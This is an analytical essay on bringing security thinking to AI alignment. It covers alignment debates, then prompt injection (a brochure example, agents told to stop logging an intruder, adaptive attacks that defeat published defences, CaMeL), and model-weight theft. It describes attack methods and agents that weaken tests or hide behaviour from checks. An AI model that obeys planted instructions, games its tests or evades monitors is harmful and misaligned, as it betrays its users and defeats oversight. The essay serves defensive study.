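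*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The second, which is deeper and rarer, is looking for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them.

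His main example is a website's password file. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could keep encrypting keys until he had hidden seven in seven places, but an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven. (The coding agent's three controls had the same weakness if they all missed the same attempts.) Someone with the deeper skill designs the site to store only a hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the site would accept as a password.

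Yudkowsky would still protect the file in case the hash can be broken, but only as a second line of defence. Replacing the invoicing company's token with one that cannot publish is the deeper kind of defence, because it removes an assumption about who will use the token and how.

Yudkowsky also argues that this kind of thinking is needed even without an enemy. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has a 10^−2300 chance of being one of these. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait is about 10^2291 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But someone who understands the program may find a bad input quickly. Yudkowsky thinks the important thing is the selection for bad inputs, which can come from an intelligent attacker or from any process that searches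 hard for a particular outcome.

The OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, treats any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. This can look obsessive, but Yudkowsky argues that such a crash has already shown the programmers to be wrong about how their code behaves, and nobody knows what else the code might do. An ordinary paranoid would instead ask for proof that an attacker could use the crash to steal data. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had earlier made a similar point in CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a response to Schneier. Companies used to send mail from an invented address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which included bank statements.

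Yudkowsky applies the security mindset to an AI system that improves itself while its developers are asleep. Someone had told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast. He answered that the developers shouldn't have to guess. They could measure the improvement and have the system suspend itself above a set limit until a programmer had checked its progress. The system should also use a new capability only after an operator has approved it, so that nobody has to notice a problem and press a button in time.

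This is good advice, and it would take little effort to follow in an ordinary deployment. But the design also assumes that the measurement works and that the system doesn't interfere with it. Yudkowsky concedes that the system may fail through some other mistake, and says this is better than having a system that hurts people even when it works as designed.

One reader of the dialogue rejected the division into two skills and thought that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. People also disagree about whether the skill can be taught. Schneier suspects that it is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. Colin Percival replied in *Security is Mathematics* (2008) that universities have taught it successfully for centuries. Cahalan wasn't fully convinced, because mathematical systems are usually closed, unlike most real ones. The dialogue's sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset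 and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), explains why this question matters for AI. A careful programmer who builds a simple internet service can look up the standard defences and use existing software. But the builders of a wholly new kind of system need the deeper skill, because they have to invent their own defences.

### A practitioner's lessons

Five years after the dialogue, elspood (2022) made the comparison from a security professional's perspective in *Security Mindset*, drawing on a career that began in September 2000 and included both defending systems and attacking them to test them.

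The post's first lesson is that security doesn't happen by accident, and elspood expects the same of alignment. Software developers plan their work with "user stories", short descriptions of something a user wants to do. For every user story, elspood asked for at least three "abuser stories". For an order form, these might describe someone who orders 2^64 + 1 items, pays minus $100, or types program code into the address field. Most engineers found this hard to learn, but having one or two people on each team who were good at it helped a great deal.

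Another lesson comes from a client whose website elspood tested every year. The site had a cross-site scripting flaw: an attacker could submit text containing code, and the site would send it to other visitors, whose browsers would run it. Each year the client added a filter for the attack in the latest report, and each year a slightly different attack got through. The proper fix is to encode the text when the site outputs it, so that browsers display it instead of running it. Still, elspood thinks lists of known attacks are worth making. The software industry needed many examples before most people understood the fix, and alignment researchers may have to manage with few or none, because the first real failure could be fatal.

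elspood also writes that the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security, mostly through incentives. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Outside pressure had much less effect. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered. For AI, elspood suggests bounties for people who report dangerous projects or find flaws. These would start small and might eventually reach a billion dollars.

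One argument for applying lessons from security to alignment is that organisations of people will build advanced AI, and those people will have the same blind spots and incentives as other developers. The other argument is about difficulty. After decades of practice in software security, elspood writes, only a few non-trivial programs could survive a year of million-dollar bounties without a payout, and alignment is probably several orders of magnitude harder.

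The part about organisations is convincing because it concerns people and doesn't depend on how an AI works. The argument from difficulty is weaker because nobody knows how to measure computer security and alignment on one scale. In the comments, elspood later wrote that the two problems may be "oblique or orthogonal" and that alignment could conceivably be solved first. The shortage of examples has also eased for reward hacking, which developers can now study in plenty of cases, but there is still no case of a system that escaped human control for good.

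A practical reason to copy security's institutions came up in the comments. One reader had posted proposals for solving parts of the alignment problem and offered $1,000 to anyone who changed his view, but nobody tried to claim it. He suspected that people gain status by solving alignment but very little by breaking someone else's solution. Security has partly corrected this imbalance with public bounties and rankings, and elspood thought they could work for alignment proposals too.

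### The exchange about formal proof

In its boldest heading, the post claims that assurance requires formal proofs, "which are provably impossible". A formal proof here is a computer-checkable mathematical demonstration that a program has some property. The claim relies on the halting problem, which no program can solve correctly for every case because it requires deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Closely related results apply to most other questions about what programs do.

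Nobody can build a checker that correctly sorts every program into secure and insecure, but a commenter pointed out that this rules out much less than it seems to. A checker may also answer "uncertain" and send the program back to its author. If programmers write their software with a proof of security in mind, the checker could approve almost everything they want to run. The commenter said this was mathematically possible, though progress had been frustratingly slow.

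In reply, elspood proposed the narrower claim that if people can formally define the important qualities of alignment, it may be possible, though very hard, to design systems that a program can check for them. The commenter accepted this claim.

The commenter was right about the halting problem, but the last clause poses a harder problem. "Never writes past the end of a buffer" is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of "does what its developers intend" that a computer could check. A proof that a model satisfies a faulty definition would leave every loophole in the definition open, and such loopholes lead to reward hacking. Proofs would still help with the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, but they have gaps there too. The same commenter had tried to work out how to prove that a program leaks nothing through side effects such as timing, and had made little progress.

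### Does training think back?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that the case for a security mindset in alignment rests on a false comparison. He took the security mindset to be the claim that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research will be hard or valuable, and he saw no reason to believe it. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for flaws in the defence and exploits them, but there is usually no such opponent when developers train an AI to have good values.

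A commenter had said that software engineering becomes computer security when the system is "thinking back", and Pope adopted the phrase. He wrote that the laws governing training determine how far a given training process leads a model to game its specification, but they are not adversaries and don't think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would be appropriate if developers created one. Until then, in his view, the real alignment question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications.

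Pope also thought the field had made enormous progress on that question, mostly by starting from large pretrained models. He cited an experiment with the language model RoBERTa. With little pretraining, the model fitted a small set of examples by memorising them or finding a shortcut, but with more pretraining it increasingly picked up the linguistic rule that the examples illustrated. This is evidence against the strong form of elspood's first lesson, that a system not designed to resist a failure will have that failure, because nobody wrote the preference for the linguistic rule into RoBERTa. The experiment does not show that more pretraining will also lead a model to prefer its developers' intentions when a loophole would score better, because no reward in the experiment favoured the shortcut.

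Other critics added that a trained model is much less brittle than a program. Flipping one bit in a program will probably crash it, but deleting random weights from a language model makes little noticeable difference. Models do tolerate random damage, but that robustness doesn't extend to deliberately chosen inputs. People regularly find "jailbreaks", messages that get chatbots to give answers their developers tried to prevent. Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program was also extremely robust against random inputs, yet an attacker could break it.

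Pope's opponents made two main replies. One was that he had misread the term. Schneier's essay begins with ants and has little to do with programming practice, so it doesn't matter whether neural networks resemble ordinary programs. The mindset is asking how a plan could fail, and an alignment plan can fail too. This reply is correct, but if the mindset is only the habit of looking for failures, Pope could accept it without agreeing that anything in training resembles an attacker.

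The other reply was that training is a search. It looks through possible models for one that scores well on a given measure and a given set of examples, and a search can find a flaw without intending to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early version of the coding agent weakens a test in 1 attempt out of 10,000. Weakening the test always earns full marks, while honest work passes half the time. If each round of training increases each behaviour in proportion to its average score, the odds of cheating double every round:

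odds after n rounds = 2^n × (1 / 9,999)

The agent cheats in about 9% of attempts after 10 rounds and about 62% after 14, though a tester who sampled a thousand attempts at the start would probably have seen no cheating. Real training methods are more complicated, but they can also make a rare behavior common.

This shows that the absence of an adversary is a poor reason to relax about rare failures during training, but it doesn't refute Pope, who was discussing the same problem under the name of specification gaming. Training also differs from an attacker in a way that helps the developer, because it reinforces only what affects the score. If the developer keeps some tests out of the scoring and never uses them to choose between versions, training has no tendency to defeat them, so they remain informative. A human attacker would look for those tests, and a scheming model might too.

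People still disagree about how often training produces a misaligned system. The commenter who had introduced the phrase about thinking back agreed that training is neutral. But he thought that most combinations of a score and a set of examples that yield a capable AI would yield a misaligned one, so developers need the security mindset to choose the right combination. Another commenter noted that the arguments for expecting misalignment have to come first, because they justify the security mindset and it can't justify them. That seems right, and it limits what either Schneier or elspood can contribute. Experience in security shows what follows if a system works against its operators, but it can't establish that training will produce such a system.

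Another commenter restated Pope's position in terms of the standard a developer has to meet. He wrote that nothing is optimising against the developer until alignment has failed, so the developer has to meet a standard of reliability, which is lower than that of security. Malicious people are an exception, he wrote, but they are less dangerous and call for different measures. Reliability here corresponds to a low average loss over likely inputs, and security to a low maximum loss.

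This rule raises the standard when a model becomes misaligned, but the developer of a scheming model that passes its tests will keep applying the lower one. The cautious course is to apply the standard of reliability to the choice of training method, where Pope has a good case, and the standard of security to the finished model's access. These are separate decisions, and applying the security standard to access often takes little effort.

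### Dullien's objection to talk of values

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, comes from the community whose habits Yudkowsky recommends, but he rejects much of how alignment researchers talk. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he is baffled that intelligent people ascribe almost magical human-like powers to what he regards as matrix multiplication with simple functions in between. He admits that somebody rightly called this description too simple, since one could also describe a brain as proteins and currents.

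Dullien's more careful version is that a language model is a large equation that produces one word after another and stops when nobody runs it. *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* compares worrying that a model might "wake up" to asking a meteorologist whether his weather calculation might. Dullien can no longer follow the discussion when people speak of a model's values or morals.

Dullien does think there is a safety problem, and he describes it in terms of probability. He writes that if we could add up a model's probabilities of producing undesirable sequences of words, we could state that it will produce one once in every N runs. Nobody can do this at present, and he regards it as the problem to solve.

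The restatement is useful, because the search argument and the one-kilobyte program need no talk of values either. But N depends on what the model reads. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, and q(x) the probability that the model responds to x with something undesirable. Then

1/N = the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all inputs x.

Suppose one input in a million leads to an undesirable response half the time and the rest are harmless. Then N is 2 million. An attacker who finds the bad input and sends nothing else reduces N to 2. An agent also affects its later inputs, because it reads the results of its earlier actions, so the probabilities measured in a test may not hold over a long task. Dullien's equation therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between reliability and security, which becomes a disagreement about p(x).

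### The demand for a demonstration

Some critics accuse alignment researchers of borrowing only part of security culture. A post by the pseudonymous writer lc recommends the part they left out, summed up in the slogan "POC or GTFO". A POC is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, and GTFO is a rude way of telling anyone without one to leave. On this view, nobody has good reason to believe in a particular flaw before seeing it demonstrated, because there are countless possible flaws and most can't be exploited.

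The post by lc gives a reason for the rule, one that applies well beyond computers. People remember warnings that came true, but they don't notice when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. They soon forget an expert who warned of a threat that never materialised, and they give no credit to one who correctly dismissed a threat, because the answer looks obvious in hindsight. Experts therefore benefit from listing everything that could go wrong.

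A commenter who agreed with lc thought this had already happened in alignment. He said that one experiment had produced a feared kind of internal misalignment in a simple setting, and that the problem went away in a later experiment by Ulisse Mini, which used a more realistic setting but attracted much less attention. He proposed testing each predicted failure first in a toy system and then in a realistic one, and no longer crediting the prediction if the failure disappeared.

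Defenders of the mindset answered by distinguishing two kinds of claim. If Alice says that Bob's software has a specific flaw, Bob can fairly ask her to demonstrate it. But if Bob says he is 99.99999% certain that his software has no serious flaws, Alice can doubt him without finding one, because many people have made that claim about software and been wrong. Even rich companies with excellent programmers publish security fixes every month.

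Critics replied that Alice's doubt rests on a long record of failed software and that no comparable record exists for advanced AI. They made the same reply about Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which treated some crashes as security problems because it presumed that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. Mozilla had no proof of concept, but the crashes involved corrupted memory, a kind of flaw that attackers had exploited thousands of times before.

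Security experts don't always wait for a demonstration before they prepare for a threat. By 2006 cryptographers were holding a conference on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, although the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15. Shor's algorithm had shown mathematically that a large enough quantum computer would break widely used codes. Alignment researchers have nothing as firm as that, because their arguments about what training produces rely on judgements that informed people dispute.

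The main reply to lc is the evidence dilemma that Shah and colleagues described, in which a demonstration of the final failure might be the failure itself. This is a good reason to prepare early and to accept weaker evidence for precautions that are easy to take, but it isn't a reason to think the failure more likely. If it were, anyone could exempt a catastrophe from the usual standards of evidence by describing it as irreversible. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. A reader responded that Yudkowsky had objected long ago to critics who accept only empirical evidence.

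Both sides could settle more than this exchange suggests, because the argument contains several separate claims.

| Claim | Concerns | What evidence could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds loopholes that score well | Training | Developers can observe this directly, and they do |
| More pretraining makes models generalise as intended | Training | Experiments can test it for each kind of task, including tasks where a loophole pays |
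| Most ways of training a capable AI produce a misaligned one | Training | Little so far, since nobody agrees on how to count the ways or recognise the result |
| Outsiders will find inputs that make a model misbehave | A deployed model | Jailbreaks have settled this |
| A misaligned model would work around its controls | A deployed model | Laboratory tests and incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, bear on it |
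| The first serious failure could be irreversible | A deployed model | Nobody can safely test the worst case, but developers can test recovery from smaller ones |

A demonstration also has to match the claim it supports. The game-playing agent that went to the coin's old spot is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and it did much the same thing in training and in the test. Alignment researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in training and very differently afterwards. One commenter rightly objected to counting such experiments as evidence for that scenario because of this mismatch. The experiments show that a model can learn the wrong goal, but not that it would hide one.

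The claim about irreversible failure is easier to test than either side usually acknowledges, at least for a particular deployment. The invoicing company can delete a copy of its database and time how long it takes to restore it from a backup. It can also revoke the agent's token and check that the agent loses access. If those drills succeed, the company can recover from some of the agent's mistakes and learn from them, and lc's standard suits it reasonably well. The developer of the underlying model can't run an equivalent drill for retrieving weights that have reached someone else's servers.

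## Prompt injection: an outside attacker who acts through the model

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that a model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker is a person with a goal, so the argument about whether training "thinks back" doesn't matter here. The invoicing company's coding agent faced one version of this attack when a customer hid instructions in an issue report. Under STRIDE, this counts as tampering, although the customer only filled in a form as the company had asked.

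### A brochure with a request in it

Suppose the invoicing company also gives each manager an AI office assistant that can open files and use the manager's email and calendar. A stationery supplier sends a brochure and, on the last page, asks any AI assistant reading it to add a reminder to phone the supplier on Friday.

1. A manager asks the agent to summarise the brochure.
2. The agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of the available tools into one long text and passes it to the model.
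3. The model's output requests the brochure, so the software opens the file and adds its contents to the end of the same text.
4. The model processes the whole text again. The line on the last page reads like a request, and the model produces a summary together with a command to add the reminder.
5. The calendar checks whether the manager's account may add reminders. It may, and the reminder appears.

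The supplier had no permission to write to the calendar, but the agent had the manager's permission and used it for the supplier. Nobody stole a password, and the calendar's check worked correctly. A reminder is harmless, but a different sentence in the brochure could make the agent send the manager's email to a stranger by the same five steps.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in outside material. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction.

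### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy, a term much older than prompt injection. Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. Users could not change the billing file themselves, but they could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them named that file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

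*The Confused Deputy*, a university lecture on the case, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the system. Nothing tied each of the compiler's actions to the right source. One remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a file and carries the right to use it. A user could give the compiler a capability for the debugging file but not for the billing file, because he never had one for that file.

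According to Stack Overflow's *ai agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026), an agent built on a language model is inherently a confused deputy, because natural language does not encode who may do what. The compiler received the file name in a separate field that a programmer could have checked, whereas the office assistant's model receives the manager's and the supplier's words in one stream.

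Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a careless program pastes them into its own command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text is added, so the database cannot read that text as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The company could put a label before the brochure saying that the rest is only data, but the label is just more text to the model. Nobody has found an equivalent of parameterised queries that works inside a language model.

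### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Security engineers assume this kind of attacker by default, but most published defences against prompt injection were tested against weaker attackers before publication.

A fixed benchmark measures the average success rate of attacks written before the defence existed, while an adaptive attacker looks for the single attack that works best, whether or not the benchmark includes it. The average also tends to make the defence look stronger than it is, because a developer who has seen the benchmark's attacks can train on them or on similar ones.

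In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. For each defence, the team chose whichever of its attack methods looked most likely to work.

The automated methods all generate candidate texts, score them by how the defended system responds, keep and revise the best, and repeat. One method uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. Another trains a second language model to write attacks, and a third repeatedly varies the texts and selects the most effective ones. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

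| Type of defence | How it works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | 3 | Above 95% for each |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth (PIGuard) |
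| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | 95% for one (MELON), and the attack bypassed the other in every case |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. Comparing each defence with its own earlier score is more informative. For example, fixed attacks succeeded against one of the trained models 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

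Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker had details of how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, text in the tool output probably caused it. A program that generated attacks without information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. When given the details, it found texts that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Such a text resembles the scheming model that alignment researchers worry about, because the harmful behaviour doesn't appear under inspection, but here an outsider causes that behaviour.

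Nasr and colleagues set no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, and they let the automated search see how confident the filters were. The results therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not what resources a criminal would need to do so. They acknowledge that a filter still stops unsophisticated attacks. But attacks with fewer resources can also do better than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites its attacks on a small budget. In one of its tests, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Human attackers did best. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

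### An old complaint about unrealistic attackers

Machine learning researchers have also made the opposite mistake and studied attackers who would never appear in practice. By 2018 they had written dozens of papers on defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model err. The best known were photographs with changes too small for a person to notice that made an image classifier mislabel them.

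Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described most of this work as abstract toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. Well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker was given a random image and could change it only by a small numerical amount. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could see, and found none.

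The usual justification was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind can blow them over. Real attackers had much more freedom than the rules allowed. People illegally streaming boxing matches cropped the picture to get past automatic detection, which their viewers didn't mind, and spammers drew their images from scratch.

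The paper also explained why it matters who moves first. If an attack method ignores the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. The defender can't do this when the attacker moves second and adapts the attack to the model.

AI agents have since provided the realistic attack scenario that was missing in 2018. An attacker who writes a web page or an email can write anything, without having to modify existing text. He often doesn't need to deceive a human reader, and a successful attack makes the agent take an action instead of producing a wrong label.

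Prompt injection went from academic research to recurring incidents in working systems in 2025, according to an industry briefing described in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an executive at the security company Check Point describes a firm that used agents to look for signs of attack in its logs. Intruders used the free text that every web request carries to tell the agent to stop recording their address for ten minutes. The agent complied, and the attack went unnoticed.

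Between July and October 2026 another company, Ox Security, examined more than half a million software components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives its results for MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol. Of the servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained planted instructions or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. The figures don't show how common these attacks are overall, because they cover only flagged servers and come from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

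Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive testing of language-model defences was worse in 2025 than adaptive testing of image classifiers had been ten years earlier. In both periods, researchers mostly tested against the attacker who was easiest to measure.

### Training the model to resist

One remedy is to train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. This requires no change to the rest of the system and reduces the number of successful attacks. But each attack still has some chance of success, and an attacker can try again.

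Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred is much lower, presumably because some targets are harder than others. These three figures don't establish Narisetty and colleagues' claim that the failure probability climbs toward certainty under repetition. Still, a company whose agent reads thousands of outside documents could not accept a 63% rate.

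More training data doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

A method called RETA tries to avoid this by rewarding a simulated attacker for writing varied training examples. It also trains the model to check whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task, instead of looking for familiar attack patterns. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested RETA against six adaptive attacks, each of which succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models used. This is a much better test than most defences had in 2025, though He and colleagues ran it on their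 own method.

### Limiting what an instruction can reach

The other remedy is to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted text and to restrict what can happen next. The best-known design is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which researchers at Google DeepMind and others published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

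CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model sees the request but never the email. It writes a short program to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the email system.

An instruction planted in the email therefore cannot add a step to the program, and can only, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, alter the value of a variable. That could still do damage, because the quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, credits the CaMeL researchers with noticing this flaw. Their interpreter fixes it by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it, then checking the tags against a policy before sending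 anything. If the address is on a trusted list, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

In the brochure example, the privileged model would write a program that opens the file, summarises it and displays the summary. The program has no calendar step, so it could not create a reminder. The supplier could still plant text that makes the summary misleading, and CaMeL does not try to prevent this.

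The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but the defended agent used about 2.8 times as much input and output text. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts and filters.

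People have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. Users who see too many requests for approval start to approve everything. Some tasks also make it hard to keep outside text separate from the agent's actions. If the manager asks the agent to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the email has to influence what the agent does.

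Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different problem when agents work together. They gave CaMeL to three agents: one that queried a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that directed the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, which the database agent and the directing agent safely handled as data. But the directing agent put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

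The researchers' fix sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the fix. The fixed version completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. An attacker who knew about the gap would target it, so the 0.2% figure probably understates the risk.

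The same doubt applies to this whole class of defences, because researchers have tested them mostly on fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* shares five authors with the CaMeL paper, but CaMeL was not among the 12 defences it tested. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a similar system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to fool it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%. The test used a weak model and one hand-written attack, which Narisetty and colleagues admit may have been a poor one. They also work for a company that builds this kind of defence.

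A partial version of the remedy has reached ordinary users. In July 2026 Willison (2026) welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outbound requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says the mode doesn't stop planted instructions from appearing in what ChatGPT reads or affecting its answers. The security specialists Clubic interviewed in October 2026 agreed that no model is infallible and that companies have to build protection around it. Given the results for training, protection around the model is the better bet, but training is still worth having as a second layer.

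### What the remedies assume about the model

Training against prompt injection relies on the model to defend itself, and assumes that it will serve its user once it can tell who gave each instruction. A model with aims of its own could ignore every planted instruction, score perfectly on prompt injection tests, and still do harm.

CaMeL relies less on the model. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) calls it an important advance and quotes a description of its language models as "fundamentally untrusted components". This is accurate for the quarantined model, but the privileged model still writes the program, and the interpreter runs any program that the policies allow. Keeping outside text away from the privileged model doesn't help if that model would write a harmful program anyway. The policies would still restrict that program, because a rule against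 sending private files to unknown addresses applies whoever caused the attempt. CaMeL's policies therefore matter more to alignment research than its division into two models.

Narisetty and colleagues also make the standard assumption that the attacker does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. An attacker with only a copy of the weights could run the model privately and refine an attack for as long as he liked before trying it on the company.

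## Theft of model weights

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's knowledge. Security engineers know this kind of problem well. The file has an owner and a location, the likely thieves have ordinary motives, and engineers can protect the file without first settling what the model's goals are. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have therefore adopted existing security methods for this problem almost unchanged.

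Most of them use the scheme from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report thanks Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director, among others.

### What the thief gets

Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, along with techniques the developer may never publish. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These are 2024 figures for old models, but someone who steals a model's weights still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it.

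The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer who hosts a model can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A stolen copy runs on the thief's computers, where the developer can't monitor requests or cut off access. The copy will still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but the thief can train it to stop refusing. People already do this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on those models are "effectively meaningless".

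The loss is also permanent, because the developer can't revoke or patch a stolen copy. RAND reports that by 2024 developers had lost control of the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time, citing leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Five attackers and five levels

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and gave each a matching security level (SL). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, reproduces the attacker definitions.

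| Category | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop these attempts |
| OC2 | A professional hacker after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far less money but much better access | SL3 can likely stop them |
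| OC4 | A capable state's standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million, help from the state | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

Each level is therefore a claim about which attackers would fail to get in, so two companies could both be at SL3 with quite different products and procedures. The claims get weaker towards the bottom of the table, where "can likely" becomes "could plausibly claim to". Such a scheme makes a developer decide how strong an opponent to plan for. The 2022 blog post criticized alignment researchers for rarely doing this.

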